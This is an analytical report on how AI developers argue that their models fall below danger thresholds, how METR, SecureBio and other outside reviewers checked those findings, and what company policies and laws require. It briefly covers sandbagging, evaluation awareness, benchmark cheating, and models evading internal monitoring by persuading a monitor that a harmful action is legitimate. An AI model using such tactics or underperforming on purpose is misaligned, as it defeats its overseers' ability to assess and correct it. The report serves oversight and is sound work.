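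When two sibling models fall on opposite sides of a threshold, readers most need to know where the threshold is and how far each model is from it. The main self-improvement test in the September card used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI wrote that this was below its "indicative threshold" for High, but the card's text does not give the threshold's value.

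If fixing 32 of the 41 bugs was too few, the cut-off must have been higher than 78.05%, so a model needed to fix at least 33. With only 41 bugs, chance could easily account for a one-bug difference. If the bugs are treated as a sample of those that researchers meet, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate runs from about 63% to 88%. The September result was therefore too imprecise to show that the true rate was below a cut-off of 80% or 85%, but it would be much more convincing if the cut-off was 95%. Readers cannot tell from the published text which of these cases applies.

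The same problem would apply in November if OpenAI used the same test and cut-off. Astra and Sol could then have received different verdicts because one fixed just one more bug than the other or because one was much better, and a margin of error would show which was the case.

A developer also needs to explain why a test result shows that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes High self-improvement as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher at the company a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Debugging is part of that job, and OpenAI gives a sensible reason for testing it, which is that bugs waste computing power and slow experiments down. But a model could fix fewer bugs than the cut-off requires and still save researchers a lot of time by writing code or running experiments. GPT-6 Astra performed strongly on a test of writing efficient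 code for OpenAI's own hardware, and OpenAI did not explain how much weight it gave that result in its verdict.

### Contrary evidence and outside checks

OpenAI's staff have described progress in self-improvement more strongly than the company's threshold findings might suggest. In July, OpenAI found that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol had by itself carried out post-training (the stage that refines a model after its main training) on Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said at a presentation that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work, and that the automated researcher now felt "pretty close".

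This doesn't contradict the finding. A researcher had given the model instructions on settings, hardware and how to check the run, and one successful run does not show that it can do such work reliably. OpenAI had also found that Sol and another GPT-5.6 model could not yet reliably design and carry out complete post-training on different models. But the self-improvement section of the system card does not discuss the Luna work, so a reader of that section cannot tell why the work did not count as evidence that Sol had crossed the threshold, or how OpenAI weighed it.

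The outside evidence in that card also concerned a higher threshold than OpenAI's finding did. METR (2026) had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below the Critical threshold, while OpenAI found that the model had not reached High. A model can be far from automating all research and still be as useful as a good engineer, so METR's judgement gave little support to OpenAI's finding, though it appeared in the same section. OpenAI reported that cheating had spoiled METR's main measurement and linked to the full account, but its summary left out the widely differing figures.

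METR's involvement was still an improvement. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* complains that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. The self-improvement section of the September card again contains only OpenAI's own tests, although outside organisations tested the model's biology and cybersecurity abilities.

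Mowshowitz also had doubts about the biology evidence for GPT-6.2. Scores on the tests for the High level had fallen slightly, and the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. He thought it unlikely that either new model had reached Critical in biology, but he was not confident, partly because he worries about sandbagging in general.

### Missing reports and withheld details

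Reed and colleagues found that some companies had published no report for their flagship models, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests to make a comparison worthwhile. Meta announced that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber threats but did not publish the results. Without published results, readers can't tell whether the findings were reassuring or how thorough the tests were. California and the EU have since required some reporting by law.

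A company can more easily defend not publishing a report for a minor update of the kind that Anthropic's 2025 policy exempted from further tests. The evidence for such a model is in the older model's report, so the company needs to publish only a comparison of the two models.

Developers also have good reasons to leave details out of the reports they do publish. A description of the most promising route to a new biological weapon could help someone follow it. In September, OpenAI withheld its detailed biology scenarios for this reason but showed them to selected outside experts. It also withheld the names of software in which Astra had found flaws, because the makers might not have fixed those flaws yet. If developers publish test questions, future models may learn the answers in training.

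In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI is most secretive about new biological threats. As Turner describes, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of Astra without its usual restrictions, to see whether simple, open-ended prompts would produce dangerous ideas. OpenAI published none of the specific findings, only the experts' conclusion that the model struggles to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. Readers have to trust the experts' judgement, though they know it was not OpenAI's alone.

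Under STREAM, Reed and colleagues gave credit for a detail that a company withheld as sensitive if a third party attested to it. They also argue that a company can publish one example question, with dangerous parts removed, without compromising the test. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons only in general terms, and an example would have shown whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

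None of these reasons clearly applies to the cut-off on a debugging test. Publishing the exact cut-off, which is somewhere above 78%, would not help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer. OpenAI might worry that a future model could learn the number and deliberately score just below it, but it already publishes its cut-offs for biology.

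## What outside reviewers found when they checked such findings

A few outside organisations have examined a developer's claim that a model is below a danger threshold, some with access to unpublished evidence. The most detailed reviews date from 2026 and concern Anthropic. The reviewers usually agreed with the company's conclusion, but often thought its published reasoning was too weak to establish it. The latest review, from November, is more critical, because METR thinks one of Anthropic's negative findings may have been wrong.

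### A finding that rested on 16 employees

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 covers the risk that AI models could automate research and development and so dangerously speed up technical progress. Anthropic rated this risk "very low". The section defending the rating is about five pages long, compared with about 45 for the section on sabotage by AI models.

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not easily take over the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The company used AI research, the field it understands best, as an early proxy for all other fields. It reasoned that if the model could not automate AI research, the risk from automated research in any field was very low.

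Anthropic stated its central claim much more strongly in the summary than in the section itself. In the summary, it described Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to fully automate research in key fields. In the section, it described the model only as "not at (or very close to)" that point, which could also be true of a model that was not far from the threshold.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous ability were already saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

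Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but five of them had given a different answer before Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic disclosed the follow-up in the model's system card, explaining that the five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had lowered their opinion of the model on reflection.

But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

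### METR's verdict on the argument

METR learned about the missing answer because Anthropic had given it unpublished material for an external review, which appeared in May. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. METR also rated each of the main claims.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's rating of the reasoning | Did METR agree with the claim? |
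|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from this route is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The same would be true if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

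METR accepted that the model lacked the ability, but was uncertain whether this made the risk low. One reason is that AI could make progress dangerously fast without automating everything. For example, models could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early proxy for other fields, but the company had given no explicit argument for this. METR had not investigated the point in depth because it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

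A more basic problem with the survey was that everyone who put the chance of crossing a threshold within three months below 50% had to give the same answer. The result would have been the same whether all fifteen respondents thought the chance was 1% or 45%, and a 45% chance would not support a rating of "very low".

METR also doubted that employees could estimate the chance accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It especially doubted that employees who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it might do with better tools.

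The survey's design may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Staff could see the safety level at stake in the title, and they read in the opening lines that Anthropic would use the survey to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose an ambiguous question leads three people to overstate a model's ability and three others to understate it. A company that checks only the high answers corrects the overstatements but not the understatements, even if it applies no pressure. METR treated this as a minor issue. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

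Staff opinion still has value despite these faults. People who use a model every day notice failures that benchmarks miss, and when the benchmarks are saturated there may be little other evidence. The problem was that Anthropic drew a strong conclusion from a few people's answers to a coarse question.

### What persuaded METR

METR reached its verdict after Anthropic sent it further material, including an analysis of how staff used the model, examples of the model's mistakes, and results on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that this material meaningfully strengthened the case for low risk, but it still needed evidence from outside the company to conclude that the risk was very low.

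That evidence came from METR's own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and from months of public use, during which nobody credibly reported that the model was automating a scientific field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report.

Months of public use provide good evidence about a model already on sale. But a developer does not have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model, and there is none for a model that stays inside the company, such as the Model 2 that Anthropic described in August. So when Anthropic made its finding, it could not have used the evidence that convinced METR.

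An outside evaluator's own tests can also be too easy to show the limits of what a model can do. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. METR had hoped to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities quickly, but Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not set one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the long-term trend, a little further evidence from Anthropic, and some weaknesses it had seen in the model, such as poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

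METR reached much the same position on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later that month. Outside reviewers do not necessarily have a better test than the developer, and they too have to reason from trends when the tests fail.

Most of METR's advice to Anthropic would take little effort to follow. The company could add a survey answer such as "less than 1%", or let people enter any percentage. It could also survey more staff, describe how much access they had to the model and for how long, and stop framing the questions around ruling out a danger. METR also suggested reporting measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time and its spending on different research inputs.

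### The terms of the review

METR began the review on 6 March, when Opus 4.6 was already in use. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the company's argument nor METR's verdict covered.

METR wrote two versions of its review because Anthropic planned to correct its report. The original version covers the report as METR first received it. The updated version allows for the expected corrections and drops two complaints, one about the miscounted answer and one about Anthropic's failure to mention that the hypothetical scaffolding improvements were "modest". METR recommends that readers use the original. This is sensible because someone who read only the corrected report and the milder review might never learn how Anthropic first presented the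 finding.

Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could say whether it had done so. Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to remove from future agreements.

A veto makes published reviews harder to interpret because readers cannot know whether a harsher one exists. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if none had appeared. The company also did not block a review that criticised its central evidence. Money was less of a concern because METR accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

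METR also depended on Anthropic to describe its own evidence honestly. In a 2025 pilot of this kind of review, the reviewers had to assume the company was answering many of their questions in good faith, and they warned that the process would not withstand a developer that tried to game it.

### Two checks on novel weapons

SecureBio reviewed another part of the February report, on chemical and biological weapons, and published its review in July. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that SecureBio received the unredacted text and 110 pages of additional material, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review.

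SecureBio agreed with both of Anthropic's ratings for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had rated the risk for known weapons as very low but not negligible. Because the model was released under ASL-3 safeguards, that rating depended on the safeguards as well as the model's capabilities.

Anthropic had called the risk from novel weapons low, with substantial uncertainty. The only measure its summary listed against this danger was continued monitoring of capabilities, so the rating was based mainly on what the model could not do. SecureBio's agreement is valuable support because SecureBio saw much more than the public did. But the statement it agreed with was cautious and left open the possibility that the risk was not low.

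A careful review of one model also offers little reassurance about a successor that arrives before the review is finished. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups to produce novel weapons. By the time SecureBio's review appeared, Anthropic had assessed Mythos 5 and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help such groups.

Anthropic disclosed no comparable check for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it also found to be below the novel-weapons threshold. In September, outside reviewers examined that finding using only published evidence. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold but had three main concerns.

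The reviewers thought the finding depended too heavily on the judgement of a few experts. Fewer than ten may have taken part in the exercises that mattered most, and only three gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons. The experts were looking for weaknesses that are hard to score automatically, such as poor strategic judgement and a lack of expert-level ideas. With only three people, one unusually harsh or generous judge could change the overall impression, and readers could not tell if the report gave only the conclusion.

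The reviewers were also concerned about a test in which the model had to work out how RNA sequences behave and design new ones. Anthropic allowed the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, and told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, since a million tokens from the related model Fable 5.1 cost $50, while Anthropic pays specialists in this field the equivalent of about $150 to $250 an hour.

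A threshold finding depends on whether the model would have scored higher with a larger budget, even if equal spending makes for a fair contest between people and models. The novel-weapons threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars, which could pay for more than $50 worth of tokens. The test did not appear to be saturated, so a higher score was possible. Larger budgets had helped a lot on some of the AI Security Institute's benchmarks and hardly at all on others, so only a trial with more tokens would show whether they helped here. The reviewers asked Anthropic to give the model more computing, to show how the score changed with the budget, or to explain why one million tokens was enough.

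The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of an independent check. Anthropic had given outside organisations a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, including those from autonomous behaviour. It had disclosed no such arrangement for chemical and biological weapons, even though the evidence there was largely subjective and the company had become less confident in its own assessment. The reviewers wanted, at a minimum, an outside assessor to receive all the unpublished data behind the finding and answers to follow-up questions, as SecureBio had.

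Their agreement with Anthropic is the weakest of the endorsements described here. They could check whether the published evidence was consistent with the conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had left anything out. As METR found with the staff survey, even a small omission can change how readers interpret a result.

### Low risk because of limited ability

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misaligned models (those with aims their developer did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe as of 15 July 2026. The claim was about overall risk, not whether a model was below a particular threshold, but METR accepted it largely because of what the models were unable to do.

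Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out eight main claims on the subject. Only the first, that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, is directly about capability. The others mostly concern how likely the models are to have harmful aims, whether the company's safeguards would limit the damage, and whether the company has thought of the right threats. METR agreed that the risk was low but, according to 春夏冬, thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

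The argument therefore depended mostly on the capability claim, and METR thought the evidence for it was poor. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert ability as a proxy for whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. METR objected that the benchmark missed important tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Models had since used such tactics in real incidents. Some of those incidents also fitted a category of hidden misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which weakened its general argument for expecting few such incidents.

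METR therefore did not trust Anthropic's methods to detect a higher risk if there had been one. A method that would find low risk whether the risk was low or high provides no evidence of safety, even when its finding is correct.

The internal version of the report described cases where models had behaved in concerning ways, and how the monitoring had responded. After reading it, METR judged that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items, run full attack exercises against its monitoring, and consider how AI might undermine the company's safety decisions.

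Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

### A threshold that may already have been crossed

METR published its next review on 5 November. It again examined automated research, this time in the August Risk Report, and had much greater access than before. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it had access to, which includes measurements from several stages of training, scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff.

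Anthropic reported in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR did not find that they had. Its position is closer to "cannot be ruled out", the conclusion that led Anthropic to add stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

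METR backed its doubts with an estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Anthropic's threshold was almost exactly a doubling, so the plausible range extends well to either side of it. The estimate is for October, so it cannot show which side of the threshold the July models were on. But it does suggest that it was hard to justify saying confidently that they were below it.

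Outsiders could easily have missed this. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and no lasting change of pace. That explanation no longer fits when he adds the company's unreleased models. He also notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the evidence they saw inside the company seems to have changed their minds.

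Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concludes from METR's public report and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company has already crossed the threshold. She also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic and Cotra may therefore differ by only a few months of progress, but under a threshold policy those months determine which obligations apply.

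Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

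Deeper access made METR's verdict better informed but no more transparent. The public must now partly trust METR instead of Anthropic, though METR has the advantage of not selling the models.

### How much comfort the record gives

On a favourable reading of these reviews, Anthropic's conclusions have mostly been right. METR agreed with them on Opus 4.6 and automated research, SecureBio on Opus 4.6 and novel weapons, and the September reviewers on Mythos 5.1. Even in November, METR disputed the threshold but not the claim that risk was low. A model can be safe even if the report on it is badly argued, and Anthropic's private evidence on Opus 4.6 was stronger than what it had published. The company also invited the criticism and corrected its report when METR found a mistake.

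But reviewers have checked very few cases. If they check three negative findings and agree with all three, the true error rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Even that figure assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes and that the findings are a random sample, but most of the findings came from one company, which chose what the reviewers saw.

Weak reasoning could also produce correct verdicts for a simpler reason. Suppose that only one model in twenty is over a threshold. A company that tested nothing and declared every model to be below it would be right 95% of the time, but would have no way of recognising the exception. A run of correct findings can therefore reflect how far the models were from the threshold rather than how well the company tested them.

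The reviews give considerable support to this less favourable reading. METR needed outside evidence to accept the finding on Opus 4.6, and in October it doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. In November, when the models had come close to a threshold, the reviewers and the company no longer clearly agreed. A developer most needs sound reasoning at that point, because it can no longer rely on most models being well below the threshold.

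Readers can't assume that private evidence fills the gaps in a published report. Such evidence reassured METR about Opus 4.6 but made METR more concerned about Anthropic's monitoring, and later about the pace of research. Someone who reads only the published report can't tell whether the evidence the company is holding back would reassure or concern them.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬, and gave up the right to veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain kinds of confidential information from what they publish, and it has the final say on what counts, although METR may disclose how much access it had. These changes were voluntary, as was Anthropic's earlier decision to open its reports to METR and SecureBio.

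## Who must review the finding under company policies, laws and government testing

The rules that bind developers require less outside scrutiny than Anthropic has accepted voluntarily. Under every company policy and law described here, the developer decides whether a model is below a threshold, and no outsider has to agree before release. The rules differ in who must read the developer's argument and in what happens if it is misleading.

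### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required almost the same review for models on either side of a threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the "affirmative case" in the staff's capability report or safeguards report was good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to receive the papers before a release, but neither had a vote.

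Anthropic also had to ask its own teams for feedback on each report and seek advice from outside experts while preparing it. But the feedback on a finished report was mainly meant to improve future assessments. The company only expected the two officers to hear it before deciding on "high-stakes issues", and did not require this even then.

When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic also had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year, plan security audits that included independent checks, and notify a US government agency that the model needed more than baseline protection. It did not have to notify the government about a model it had found to be below the threshold. Officials could therefore learn from the notice about a danger that Anthropic had recognised or could not rule out, but not about one it had missed. The governance commitments in the current policy no longer include this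 notice.

Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had followed its own procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that a capability report existed and had reached the board without checking whether its conclusion was right. The current policy keeps both the promise and the restriction.

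Checking whether a company followed its procedures can still expose weak evidence. Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy includes the results of its own review after the first year (Anthropic, 2026). The company found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was low, but these were faults in the evidence that its models were below the thresholds, and it found them only because it reviewed its earlier work.

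In February 2026, Anthropic went further than its policy required. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to write an affirmative case about the dangers of models with misaligned goals. Anthropic chose not to use its negative finding to avoid that work, and published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In effect, a comparison with an earlier model had replaced the threshold as the trigger for the report.

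Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, moves most of this process from individual models to the periodic risk reports. Staff draft a report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and then send it to the board and the trust, whose own approval is required only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

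At least 200 employees must now receive the full report, and the rest of the regular staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Under version 2.2, most staff saw only summaries. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and one of the people who can receive these reports must be an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. These arrangements apply whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. They are useful because an employee who works with a model every day may notice that a report understates the model's abilities.

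Anthropic calls outside review of its risk reports an experiment and says it will work towards making it a regular practice. It has to complete one only when two conditions hold together:

- the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research
- the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

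The first condition depends on the company's own finding. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide alone that the second condition holds. Suppose that Anthropic wrongly concludes that AI has not yet doubled the pace of its research, and also redacts most of the evidence. Outsiders then have more reason than usual to want an independent review, but Anthropic has no duty to hold one because of its mistaken finding. The August 2026 Risk Report came close to this situation. METR could question the report's negative finding because Anthropic had invited METR to see the private evidence.

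These conditions do not depend on the biological thresholds. The policy would not automatically require an outside review if Anthropic found that a model had crossed the threshold for novel weapons, or if it found that the model had not.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill some of this gap. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of all or part of any risk report, even if no model has crossed a threshold. It also approves the choice of reviewers. The policy gives no one else outside the company's management a way to force an independent review of a negative finding. However, the review may be private, so the public might never learn the result.

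For a full review, Anthropic must send the report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, with only the redactions that the law or its legal rights require. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Apart from confidential information, the reviewers may publish what they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. METR had less freedom in its first reviews, when Anthropic could veto publication. But the reviewers receive the report after the two officers have approved it, so the review can correct a decision only after it has been made.

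Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings works differently from its others. A model crosses it as soon as it is plausible that the model could carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen, and accepts that the argument may at first be simple and rest mostly on what the model cannot do. Because the threshold is so low, a developer that followed the recommendation would have to write out its inability argument for a model that had crossed it. More people would read that argument than if the model were below the threshold.

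The company thinks that outside bodies, rather than the developers themselves, should ultimately decide which developers have to provide a risk analysis and whether their arguments are good enough.

### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the capability report, assesses whether the model has reached a threshold and recommends what to do. If the model has reached one, the panel also assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, advises OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the panel. Currently, the company could release a model as though it were below a threshold even if the panel had concluded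 that it might be over it.

OpenAI decides whether to use outside testers. Under its 2025 framework, the company brings in third parties to test a model's dangerous abilities if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable testers are available. It has done this often. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations of early versions of the company's models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups looked at hacking, deception, long autonomous tasks and whether the model could plan laboratory work. The company describes these tests as a supplement to its own evaluations, so they inform its finding, but no outside party has to endorse the finding.

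A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), covers the company's legal duties. It describes a finding that a model has or has not reached a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This gives the company wide discretion, although OpenAI also promises safety margins. More usefully, the company commits to writing down why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The commitment covers every model within the legal definitions, so even a model below the higher risk levels needs a written justification. The Safety Advisory Group informs the justification, as do outside experts "as available and appropriate".

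Much of this was changing in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and described the original version as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That month it also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to a news summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading the work could bring in more expertise, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is accountable for a finding.

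The newer rules depend less on thresholds. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, the company now uses safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A developer that follows such rules has to argue that its model is safe at each stage, even if the model has crossed no threshold.

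OpenAI's September guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which models misbehave. In a safety case on these topics, the company could explain thoroughly how it contains a model but simply assume that the model cannot help someone make a weapon.

The same is true of the company's most ambitious outside review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced that staff from the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These matter for every model, but they are not the evidence that a model is below a capability threshold.

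Critics also think the assessors will see too little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

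Conversations with staff would be especially valuable for checking a negative finding, because an employee might mention a test that the company dropped and didn't list in its system card.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels. When a model's test results reach the alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve. If the model reaches the Critical Capability Level, one of these bodies must also find the safety case adequate before general release.

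Senior reviewers become involved when a model reaches the alert threshold, while the finding is still "not crossed". In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability level above it, so Google DeepMind planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. This approach is sensible because a negative finding is least reliable when a model is close to the capability level.

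The councils' review helps only if the tests set off an alert, because the framework has no equivalent step for a model that stays below the alert threshold. If weak elicitation keeps a capable model's score under that threshold, the framework doesn't require a response plan, a safety case or anyone to review them. The company did go further with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which it wrote a safety case on scheming that outsiders reviewed.

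### The EU Code of Practice

In the EU, the law determines whether the main duties apply, rather than a developer's own thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, whatever the provider's own tests show. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

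A signatory still decides which risk tier a model belongs to and whether the risk is acceptable. But it must explain the decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the signatory must justify why it considers the risks acceptable, detail the safety margins and name the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would fail. These requirements apply whether the signatory relies on a below-threshold finding or on safeguards. OpenAI's commitment to write such a justification closely follows this part of the Code.

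The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, in addition to the developer's own tests. There are two exemptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or must have gone through the full process of assessment. The new model must not score higher on relevant light tests, and the developer must know of no change that could raise the risk.
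- The developer has made its best efforts to find qualified evaluators and has failed. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer does not qualify for either exemption just because it has found a model to be below a threshold. A new flagship that clearly outperforms its predecessors should not qualify for the first exemption, so the Code calls for an outside evaluation even if the developer thinks the model is far from dangerous. None of the company policies described above calls for an outside evaluation in that case.

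Both exemptions have weaknesses. Under the first, the developer makes the comparison with the reference model, using light tests that can have the same elicitation and coverage problems as any others. Each update in a series of small ones could also pass as similar to the one before. Few organisations can test whether a model can help with biological weapons, so the second exemption could apply quite often. A developer that uses either exemption has to justify it in the Model Report, which at least lets the AI Office object. Outside evaluators test the model, but that doesn't establish whether the developer's argument follows from the results.

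The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, a provider can be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request, which can include a misleading negative finding. But the Commission does not have to approve a Model Report before release, so a regulator might read a mistaken finding only after the model is on sale. The public may see little of the reasoning, because the Code asks developers to publish only a summary, and only when that is necessary to deal with the risks.

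### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it defines thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

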